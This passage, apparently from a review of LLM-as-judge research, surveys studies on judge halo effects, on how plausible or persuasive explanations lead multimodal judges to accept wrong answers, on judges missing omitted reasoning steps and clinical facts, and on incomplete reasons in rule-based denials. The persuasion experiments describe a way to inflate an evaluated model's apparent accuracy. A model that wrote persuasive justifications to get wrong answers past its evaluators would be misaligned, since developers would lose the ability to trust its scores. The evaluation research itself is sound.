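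They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. Reordering sentences, for example, harms coherence but not the fluency of each sentence, so only the coherence score should fall. The tests showed that even GPT-4 confused criteria. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the same mistake when explaining their scores, marking summaries down for faults unrelated to the criterion.

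One explanation is that judges substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, which is how Chehbouni and colleagues interpret the work of Hu and colleagues. This would explain why full rubrics improved agreement with people by only 4% at most in the tests by Murugadoss and colleagues. But it can only be part of the explanation, because ChatGPT's fluency scores changed when G-Eval's criteria replaced SummEval's, so it did not ignore the prompt. The two judges that Haldar and colleagues studied also had a separate set of internal features for each criterion, so they at least distinguished the criteria before giving a score.

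Two scores can correlate without a halo effect, because a writer who is good at one thing is often good at another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judges that score essays, measured the correlation that remained after accounting for the essays' real quality. This averaged 0.264 for the judges and ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 for human raters. But when the audit analysed people and judges together, the same people's figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The judges show a halo effect, but the figures don't show whether it is larger than the human one.

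The usual advice is to ask about one criterion at a time, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their main tests. This stops a judge's score for one criterion from influencing the next within the same response. But the judge still sees the text's other qualities, and Hu and colleagues found that judges confused criteria even when scoring only one.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

The halo matters most when it affects the verdict on a property that good writing cannot establish. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether an explanation changes a judge's verdict on the answer it accompanies. In their benchmark, JUPE, a multimodal judge receives an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is right. The judge has no reference answer but can check the proposed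 answer against the image. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong, and wrote supporting explanations of 80 to 100 words. Fourteen judges from five model families chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts counted as rejecting the answer.

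Some explanations were plain justifications of the answer. One, for a chart of national income, was that Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand edge and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia is second lowest. Others were reasoning traces that the model wrote together with its answer. For a third group, the model rewrote these traces using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and expert endorsement. The two controls were a vacuous text that mentions "key visual elements" without naming any, and a reasoning trace taken from another question.

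| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched trace | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges were already poor at catching wrong answers, and explanations made them worse. A plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5, so on average it had no more effect than a plain justification. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in the explanations did not correlate with the size of the drop.

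Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added. With the vacuous text instead, it accepted the answer 10% of the time, which gives some idea of how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

### Readier to accept, hardly better at telling right from wrong

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they may have become better judges or just more lenient ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer seems and accepts the answer if that impression is above some threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If each set follows a normal distribution with the same spread, two numbers describe the judge. Discriminability,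 *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A judge with a lower *c* accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*),

*c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)],

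where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. With the average rejection rates for no explanation, *z*(0.424) = −0.19 and *z*(0.233) = −0.73, which gives

*d′* = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and *c* = ½(−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46.

With a plain justification, *z*(0.297) = −0.53 and *z*(0.126) = −1.15, so

*d′* = −0.53 + 1.15 = 0.61 (from unrounded values) and *c* = ½(−0.53 − 1.15) = −0.84.

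The criterion (*c*) fell by 0.38, while discriminability (*d′*) barely moved. When Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and averaged the changes, *c* changed by −0.39 (95% interval −0.50 to −0.29) and *d′* by +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). *d′* may have changed modestly in either direction, but the shift towards acceptance is clear. We can't determine the cause from these numbers. The judges may have lowered their standards, or the explanations may have made every answer look more correct by about the same amount, which has the same effect on *c*.

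Overall accuracy shows little of this shift. The judges were right 58.3% of the time without explanations and 56.4% to 56.7% with plausible ones, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. The shift matters more if a developer uses the judge to estimate how good another model is. Of the 180 answers, 47% are right. At the average rates above, the judges would accept 67% of them without explanations and 78% with plain justifications, so the model being evaluated would appear to improve by 11 points with no more right answers than before.

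### What produced the shift

A coherent case for the particular answer proposed seems to sway a judge. The mere presence of an explanation wasn't responsible, since the vacuous text moved the judges slightly towards rejection. Fluency alone doesn't seem to have been responsible either. The vacuous text had the lowest perplexity of all the explanations, at 32, compared with 45 to 60 for the plausible ones, although the people who checked a sample found it less readable. The bigger difference was in whether the text supported the answer. People gave the plausible explanations in the sample an average of 4.5 out of 5 for reading as reasoning towards the proposed answer, and the controls 1.9. The mismatched traces, which were readable but argued for something else, made all 14 judges much more likely to reject.

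The judges could answer only 52% of the main questions themselves, and it's reasonable to give some weight to an argument when you are unsure. So the researchers also tested 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. This effect is smaller than on the main questions, but it occurred even though the judges usually had the evidence and could use it.

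An explanation seems to raise a judge's score for a wrong answer more when the two are written as one piece of text, as they often are in practice. Six open judges rated wrong answers about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when a separate explanation came with them, and 20 to 23 points higher when the answer and explanation formed a single response.

### Two judges that resisted, and attempts at a remedy

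Explanations made 12 of the 14 judges reject fewer wrong answers. The rejection rate fell by an average of 20 points for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna seem to have resisted the justifications for different reasons. The content of an explanation had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the text was plain, persuasive, a reasoning trace or vacuous. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with *d′* up by 0.50 for plain justifications, but vacuous text also raised its *d′* by 0.29. Its resistance did not carry over to a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, where plain justifications reduced its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0%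 to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only Gemini judge to run with more than minimal reasoning, which may have helped it. Asking six open judges to reason before their verdict reduced the effect of plain justifications but did not remove it.

The researchers tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions in a test with ten judges and persuasive explanations. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 24.4% of those shown with one.

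| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warnings had almost no effect. Asking judges to be cautious worked best, but two small Gemma models account for nearly three quarters of the total gain, and two judges rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than before. The request mostly moved the threshold for accepting an answer back, and it barely improved the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculated from the average rates, *d′*, which measures that ability, rises only from 0.52 to 0.55.

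If the problem is mainly a shifted threshold, a developer with some labelled answers could correct for it by setting a stricter pass mark. Each judge would need its own mark, since the shifts vary so much between judges. A developer who only needs to know whether an answer is right can more simply remove the explanation before the judge reads the answer. That won't help when the explanation itself is being judged.

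## Wrong steps and missing steps in a chain of reasoning

Judge models find wrong steps far more reliably than missing ones, although the problem and the solution together give them enough information to find either. Suppose a shop sells 14 boxes at $3 each and gives a quarter of its takings to charity. One solution adds 14 and 3 to get takings of $17 and a donation of $4.25. A judge can point to the addition as the step that does not follow. Another solution gives only the correct answer, $10.50, with no working.

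### Detecting a wrong step

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three judges on both defects. They started with a public collection of model-written solutions to math problems, in which people had labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions, 8 to 30 steps long, whose steps were all correct and useful. They call step validity "causal" faithfulness.

A model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. One kind of edit turned "add 19*x*" into "subtract 19*x*". Another turned "5! = 120" into "4! = 24", which is true but not the step the solution needs.

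In the first experiment, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. Mittal and Arike repeated the test with the original steps to measure false alarms. The last column gives *d′*, a measure of how well a judge tells wrong steps from correct ones, calculated here from the other two columns.

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | *d′* |
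|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most wrong steps, but it was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling them from correct ones. It simply objected more often.

The wrong steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. It caught 93% to 95% of the edits that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those that reworded much of the step. There were only 37 of these larger edits, so the second figure is rough. Still, the gap suggests that judges may do worse on explanations in ordinary prose, which contain fewer symbols to check. The rewrites also varied in quality, so some of the misses may be steps that still followed.

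### Finding where the mistake is

In the second experiment, the judge read the whole solution and either named the first step that did not follow or reported that every step was valid.

| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Altered step named | Correct solutions flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 1.21 |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 1.81 |

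The judges flagged about nine in ten of the altered solutions, but also around half of the correct ones. Length explains some of these false alarms, because a judge has 13 chances to raise one in a solution of median length (13 steps). If o4-mini had raised false alarms independently at its single-step rate of 10.4%, it would have flagged 76% of correct solutions. It actually flagged 40.4%, which is still bad for a judge.

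When a judge flagged an altered solution, it named the wrong step 28% to 37% of the time. Those verdicts count as detections even though the judge objected to a step that people had approved. The judges tended to name a step that came too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious. In 76% to 81% of the solutions they flagged, the step they named was within two steps of the mistake, which could still help a person checking the solution.

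Newer models have since surpassed all three judges. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the related task of finding the first mistake in a step-by-step record of an AI agent's work. Unlike explanations, these records include actions and their results, and many are much longer than a mathematical solution.

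| Type of work | Average steps | First mistake named (best judge) | Detection F1 (best judge) | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that contained a mistake) and recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flagged). Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The last column, calculated from the make-up of each set, weakens that conclusion for the longer runs. Three quarters of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have an F1 almost as high as the best real judge's. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but its reported precision implies that it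 also flagged about 55% of the correct ones, which is close to GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate on whole mathematical solutions.

A smaller gap appears in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), another test on agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The suggested reason is that an early mistake causes later ones, which makes the first harder to identify. This probably does not explain the results on mathematical solutions. Changing one step in a solution may also mean that later steps no longer follow, but a judge misled by those later steps would place the first error too late, and the judges placed it too early.

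The text does seem to contain the information needed to locate a mistake. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on runs that people had labelled, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. It may also have learned the annotators' conventions about what counts as a mistake, but even so, a trained model could find the right step more often from the text.

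### Scoring a solution with steps removed

In their third experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution. The judges then rated how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 to 4. This rating, called coverage, corresponds to completeness. A score of 3 meant that most of the relevant steps were there, and a 2 meant that several important ones were missing.

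| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

The average score was still around 3 when 70% of the middle steps were removed. This is partly because the deletions spared the beginning and the end, so a 13-step solution would lose 6 steps and keep 7, which is just about "most". But the judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more of the important reasoning. The rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores was at most 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was close to zero when few steps were missing.

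GPT-4.1, not people, produced the reference scores, using the same rubric but with access to the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. They are therefore a weak standard for the correct score, especially since some of the deleted steps may not have been essential. Still, the extra information changed GPT-4.1's scores. When half of the middle steps were missing, it gave the shortened solutions an average of 3.39 without that information and 2.44 with it. Some of that drop may come from the disclosure that steps were missing, but the rest suggests that GPT-4.1 could recognise the gaps when it had the missing steps as input.

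Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, removed a single required step from worked solutions to school maths problems and asked four small judge models whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3% of them, but it did not approve everything, since it flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact.

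These verdicts are easier to defend given the judges' instructions. A judge asked only about validity can reasonably pass a solution that omits the multiplication, because the shop's donation of $10.50 still follows from the problem. A developer who wants complete explanations has to ask the judge about missing steps separately.

### Why a gap is harder to notice

To notice a missing step, a judge has to work out what should have been there. A capable model can often do this so easily that it fills in the step and carries on. Madiraju gave a small Gemma model partial chains of reasoning with one intermediate number either deleted or replaced by a wrong one. When the number came late in the chain, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5% after a replacement. Filling in the missing number is the right way to solve the problem, but a judge of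 completeness must also recognize that the number came from its own working and not from the text.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a school geometry exam. A student wrote that all three sides of a triangle were 3 "by the Law of Cosines", without showing the algebra. The student also skipped other parts of the argument, such as why the chosen conditions allow only one triangle. An expert gave the answer 9 out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave it full marks, on the grounds that mentioning the law implied that the student had done the algebra.

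Models miss omissions even when they are given the original text, so the difficulty cannot lie only in reconstructing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Inserted lines were much easier to find, with three models scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for using a judge to find a single missing step.

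Fu and colleagues propose that models miss gaps because of attention, the mechanism by which they retrieve information from other parts of their input. Attention works by matching against words that are present, and a gap contains no word to match. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also marks where the gap is, so it would probably help whatever the cause. The models they tested are all well behind current ones.

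*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in judges that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note had one fact that was added, altered or missing, and a correct version for comparison. Across eight judge setups, the judge ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and chance was 50%.

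Most of these tests used one GPT model with its reasoning turned off, which may have made omissions especially hard to find. But a Gemini model that did reason showed the same pattern with two of the designs, at 95% to 96% for added or altered facts and 55% to 68% for missing ones. People may not have this weakness, since in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they missed most of both.

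### Listing what should be there

Telling the judge to look for omissions, taking several votes, and using software to improve the prompt did not solve the problem. These changes mostly made the judge flag more notes or fewer notes, whether or not a fact was missing. Among the designs that gave a score, the best caught 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones.

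The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced an open question about what was missing with a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built one version as a chain of separate model calls, which caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that followed the same procedure, with reasoning turned on, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions were clear improvements but still missed most omissions.

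A judge can use the transcript to list what a clinical note should contain, and it can use a written rule to do the same for some official decisions. For a chain of reasoning, the judge usually has to solve the problem before it can list the necessary steps. The list is then only as good as the judge's own solution, and the judge may unfairly penalise an explanation that takes a different valid route.

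Even with a ready-made list, judges do not match experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, such as unjustified uses of a lemma, into correct proofs of six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily.

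| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judges with only the problem and the proof | At most 0.53 |
| Judges with a reference solution and marking scheme as well | Below 0.70 |
| Two experts | 0.76 |

The extra material raised the judges' agreement with the experts by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini, did worse with it, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution. The set is small. The judges included Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 but not today's strongest models, which are much better at mathematics and may also be better at grading it.

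### Finding the flaw and scoring it too generously

A judge can also find a flaw and still give too high a score. Mao and colleagues collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and gave four judge models a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score on 37.9% of the answers and was at least two points off on 26.3%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, the two human scores matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

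In one answer, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro flagged this as a major error but still gave the answer 11 out of 14, because the later steps were consistent with the incorrect function. The expert gave it 2. In another answer, a student checked three terms of a sequence and concluded that the whole sequence was geometric. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the missing general proof and took off one point. It also flagged a mistake in a later sum, but still gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

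In these two cases, the judge had the relevant information and took it into account, but penalized the flaw differently from the expert. Many teachers give credit for sound work after an early mistake, so the expert's score is not the only reasonable one. But the close agreement between the two human graders suggests that they shared a marking policy that the judges did not apply.

Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off:

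| Source of the disagreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| How heavily to penalise an error | 40.6% |
| Gaps in the logic | 31.3% |
| Skipped steps or unusual presentation | 28.1% |

With a separate checking stage in the prompt, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's scores that were at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Such a stage may help a judge find more flaws, but it does not specify how many points to deduct for each. A developer could instead ask the judge only to list the flaws, then subtract a fixed number of points for each kind.

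Judges did better on answers that models had written in the style of students than on answers from real students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 67.6% of the model-written answers and 37.7% of the real ones. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how it would grade a model's explanation, but the gap means that a judge tested only on model-written text may do much worse on human work.

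## Whether an explanation of a decision gives all the reasons

An explanation's completeness is easier to check for a decision made under written rules than for a mathematical solution. A housing agency's rules, for example, list the conditions for approval, so a program can work out which ones a rejected applicant fails. Researchers can compare an explanation with those failed conditions and measure how often a judge model detects a missing reason.

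### Right decisions with incomplete grounds

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 452 cases in which a model applies written rules to facts and justifies its decision. The cases involve public policies, contracts, administrative regulations and trades between basketball teams. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it because of a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. A grader who looked only at the decision would mark both right.

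For each case, a reference sets out the grounds that a full justification needs. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims in each response without seeing the reference, and a program then compared the two. To count as complete, a response has to pass five checks:

| Check | What the response must do |
|---|---|
| Rule use | Apply the governing rule to each condition |
| Conditions | Reach the right judgment on every required condition |
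| Evidence | Support those judgments with the material supplied |
| Aggregation | Combine all the required judgments into the decision |
| Outcome | Reach the right decision |

The label covers more than completeness, because wrong or unsupported grounds fail the checks, as missing ones do. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label on 87.1% of them.

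Among responses with the right decision, the share that gave incomplete grounds ranged from 24.8% for the best of the six models to 76.7% for the worst, with a mean of 40.2%. All six are open models, and the labs' strongest models might do better. In a matched comparison, telling the models to cover every condition and every applicable rule lowered the mean only from 40.1% to 38.1%.

The standard is strict. In one contract case, a single contradicted condition was enough for a negative answer. The response judged all three conditions correctly and based its answer on the contradicted one, which is sound reasoning, but it counted as incomplete because it did not explain how the other two entered the decision. This requirement accounts for only a small part of the problem, since the mean was still 35.7% after Zhao and colleagues dropped the aggregation check. Even without that check, a response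 that judged only the decisive condition would have failed.

### How well judges notice

Zhao and colleagues then gave the responses to fifteen prompted judges and three reward models, all of them existing evaluators. The evaluators saw the rules, the facts, the reasoning and the decision, but not the reference. The prompted judges also had a rubric that described the five checks and warned that a valid shortcut was not enough, so they had the information and criteria they needed to find the gaps.

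The table gives the AUROC for telling complete responses from incomplete ones. The last two rows show reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, both from the same 9-billion-parameter model.

| Evaluator | All responses | Right decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (best existing evaluator on all responses) | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (best on right decisions) | 0.676 | 0.573 |
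| Reward model trained on whether the decision is right | 0.730 | 0.589 |
| Reward model trained on completeness | 0.799 | 0.692 |

The first column overstates how well the judges can tell whether an explanation is complete. A response with the wrong decision is incomplete by definition, so a judge can beat chance there just by recognising wrong decisions. When every decision was right, the best existing evaluator scored 0.573, not far above chance.

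One case required evidence that an applicant's father had received treatment and had probably left the army because of a disability. The only facts given were that he had served and lost a leg. The response said he was "likely discharged", which nothing in the file supported, but correctly concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Three judge models gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98 that the response met every requirement.

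Judge models also seem to fill in missing rules, much as they do with deleted steps in mathematical solutions. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, includes a solution that derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it.

The reward model trained on completeness received the same text as the one trained on decisions, but its AUROC was about 0.10 higher, so the text contained information that the other evaluators had not used. Some of the gain could come from learning the quirks of the automatic labels, but the gain remained when Zhao and colleagues used the human labels instead (0.668 against 0.531). The trained model was still far from reliable, detecting only 33.6% of the incomplete responses with correct decisions at its chosen threshold.

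Errors in the labels may account for some of the judges' poor results. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the contract cases, where the automatic labels matched the human ones 97.8% of the time. It scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on the other three kinds of case, where the labels matched 79% to 86% of the time. The kinds of case also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of bad labels from that of harder material.

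### Fixing the stated reason and failing again

A missing reason does the most harm when somebody acts on the explanation. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, had the federal rules for public housing in the United States and an application from a family that had net assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact alone bars admission. The model explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. That explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again because of the home.

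Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, uses this case to introduce *recourse validity*. An explanation has this property if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. More formally, let *x* be the facts of the case and *D*(*x*) the decision under the rules. Let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites as reasons and *G* the facts that define the request, such as which student grant the person wants. The person can change only the cited facts outside *G*, which form the set Δ = *C* \ *G*. The explanation is recourse-valid if

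*D*(*y*) = ALLOW for some *y* that matches *x* on every fact outside Δ.

For the family, Δ contains only the assets. Every *y* that matches *x* on the other facts still includes the home, so the answer is always a denial. If the explanation had cited both the assets and the home, Δ would contain both, and the family could qualify by changing both.

The rules alone are enough to tell when an explanation that gives only one true reason will fail. Call a set of facts a *reason* if, with the request fixed, they guarantee a denial whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of the set does. The family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ includes at least one fact from every reason.

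To prove this, first suppose an explanation cites no facts from one of the reasons. Changing only the cited facts leaves that reason in place, and it guarantees another denial. Conversely, suppose no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial. Then the uncited facts guarantee a denial by themselves, so they contain a reason from which the explanation cites nothing.

An explanation that gives just one complete reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. For example, a document system might refuse an edit for two reasons. One is that the user is outside the team and the document is private. The other is that the user is outside the team and the document is locked. Joining the team removes both reasons, so an explanation that gives either one in full shows the user a way to make the edit. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so neither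 is enough on its own.

### How often one reason is enough

Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into programs. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and four control access to documents, code and computing resources. For six of the seven, in at least 95% of the denials that had two or more reasons, acting on any single correct reason would not have reversed the decision. The exception was a set of rules modelled on GitHub, where the reasons for denial share a fact about the user's role.

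Denials with several reasons were common in the benefit rules, making up 2,176 of the 3,108 possible denials for food assistance. But this figure counts every combination of facts equally, and real applicants are not spread evenly over the combinations, so it does not show how often agencies deny people for several reasons.

Twenty language models then explained a sample of the denials, with the rules in their prompts. On the denials that had several reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations depended heavily on the model:

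| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models | 92% to 99% |

Frontier models mostly avoid the family's problem, except when a decision has many reasons. With four or more reasons, their average fell to 84%, and the small open models' average fell to 12%.

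Checking whether an explanation cites a true reason does not reveal whether it leaves out others. For the small open models, this check predicted recourse, meaning whether the person could succeed by changing the cited facts, with an AUROC of 0.93 when a denial had one reason but 0.49 when it had several. Even among explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% left the person without recourse.

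The prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which may have encouraged the models to stop after one reason. When Arunkumar V asked for an explanation addressed to the applicant, at any length, nine of the 11 small models gave all the reasons more often. Adding an instruction to name every rule behind the denial worked better still for most of them. It raised the rate of complete explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking what the person should change did not help. Having the program work out all the reasons and put them in the prompt worked best, bringing three small models to an average of 95%.

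### Asking whether the advice would work

A judge isn't needed if a program can compute every reason. But many organisations have their rules only as text, and for them a judge model might be a substitute. Arunkumar V gave three judges the case, the rules, the request and an explanation, then asked for three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the stated reasons were true of the case, whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts named as reasons and nothing else, and overall quality. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of denials from the set with several reasons.

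| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would it work | AUROC, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Each AUROC measures how well a rating separates recourse-valid explanations from the rest. The ratings for true reasons hardly separated them, but the judges weren't necessarily wrong. The explanation that the family received gives a true reason, so a judge that rates it 5 has correctly answered the developer's question, which was about the wrong property.

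On the second question, GPT-6 Luna ranked a working explanation above a useless one 97% of the time. It read the same rules and the same explanation as for the first question, so the information was already available, and the second question led the judge to use it. GPT-6 Luna's average ratings also put the 20 models in almost the same order as the exact computation did (a rank correlation of 0.99), so a developer could use the ratings to choose a model.

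The second question probably works because it gives the judge a task it can carry out, instead of asking it to search for something missing. The judge can apply the rules again to the family with fewer assets and reach the one about the home. Telling a judge to look for omissions helps much less. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues studied, one such instruction raised the share of omissions caught from 16.4% to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms.

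The quality ratings did nearly as well without mentioning the outcome, which seems to count against this account, but they did so partly because the judges had just answered the outcome question. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question per call, its AUROC stayed at 0.97 for the outcome but fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for quality. An AUROC of 0.89 is still high, so a strong judge considers much of what the outcome question covers even when asked only how good an explanation is for the person denied.

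### When a better question is not enough

Qwen3.8-27B had the same rules and question as the other judges but reached only 0.67. Its general quality rating did better, at 0.84. It may have struggled to apply the rules to changed facts, in which case asking it to do so would add errors. Three judges are too few to show how much ability the outcome question requires, so a developer would have to try the question on cases with known answers.

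Some judges hardly respond to a change in the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers kept each response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but this happened in only 16.8% of the cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect, but that seems unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

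Small changes in wording can also change a judge's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, judges were less consistent with their own answers when a request was reworded, on all four tasks tested. The outcome question should therefore be tested in different wordings before anyone relies on it.

The judge also needs the rules. When Arunkumar V removed them from the prompt Gemma-4-31B used to write explanations, its share of recourse-valid explanations fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Arunkumar V did not test judges without the rules, but a judge that has to work out what would happen under them would probably be affected in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues varied what a judge saw on 166 answers. Supplying the source accounted for the whole gain of 32 percentage points in the share of errors found, while spelling out the requirements mainly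 reduced false alarms.

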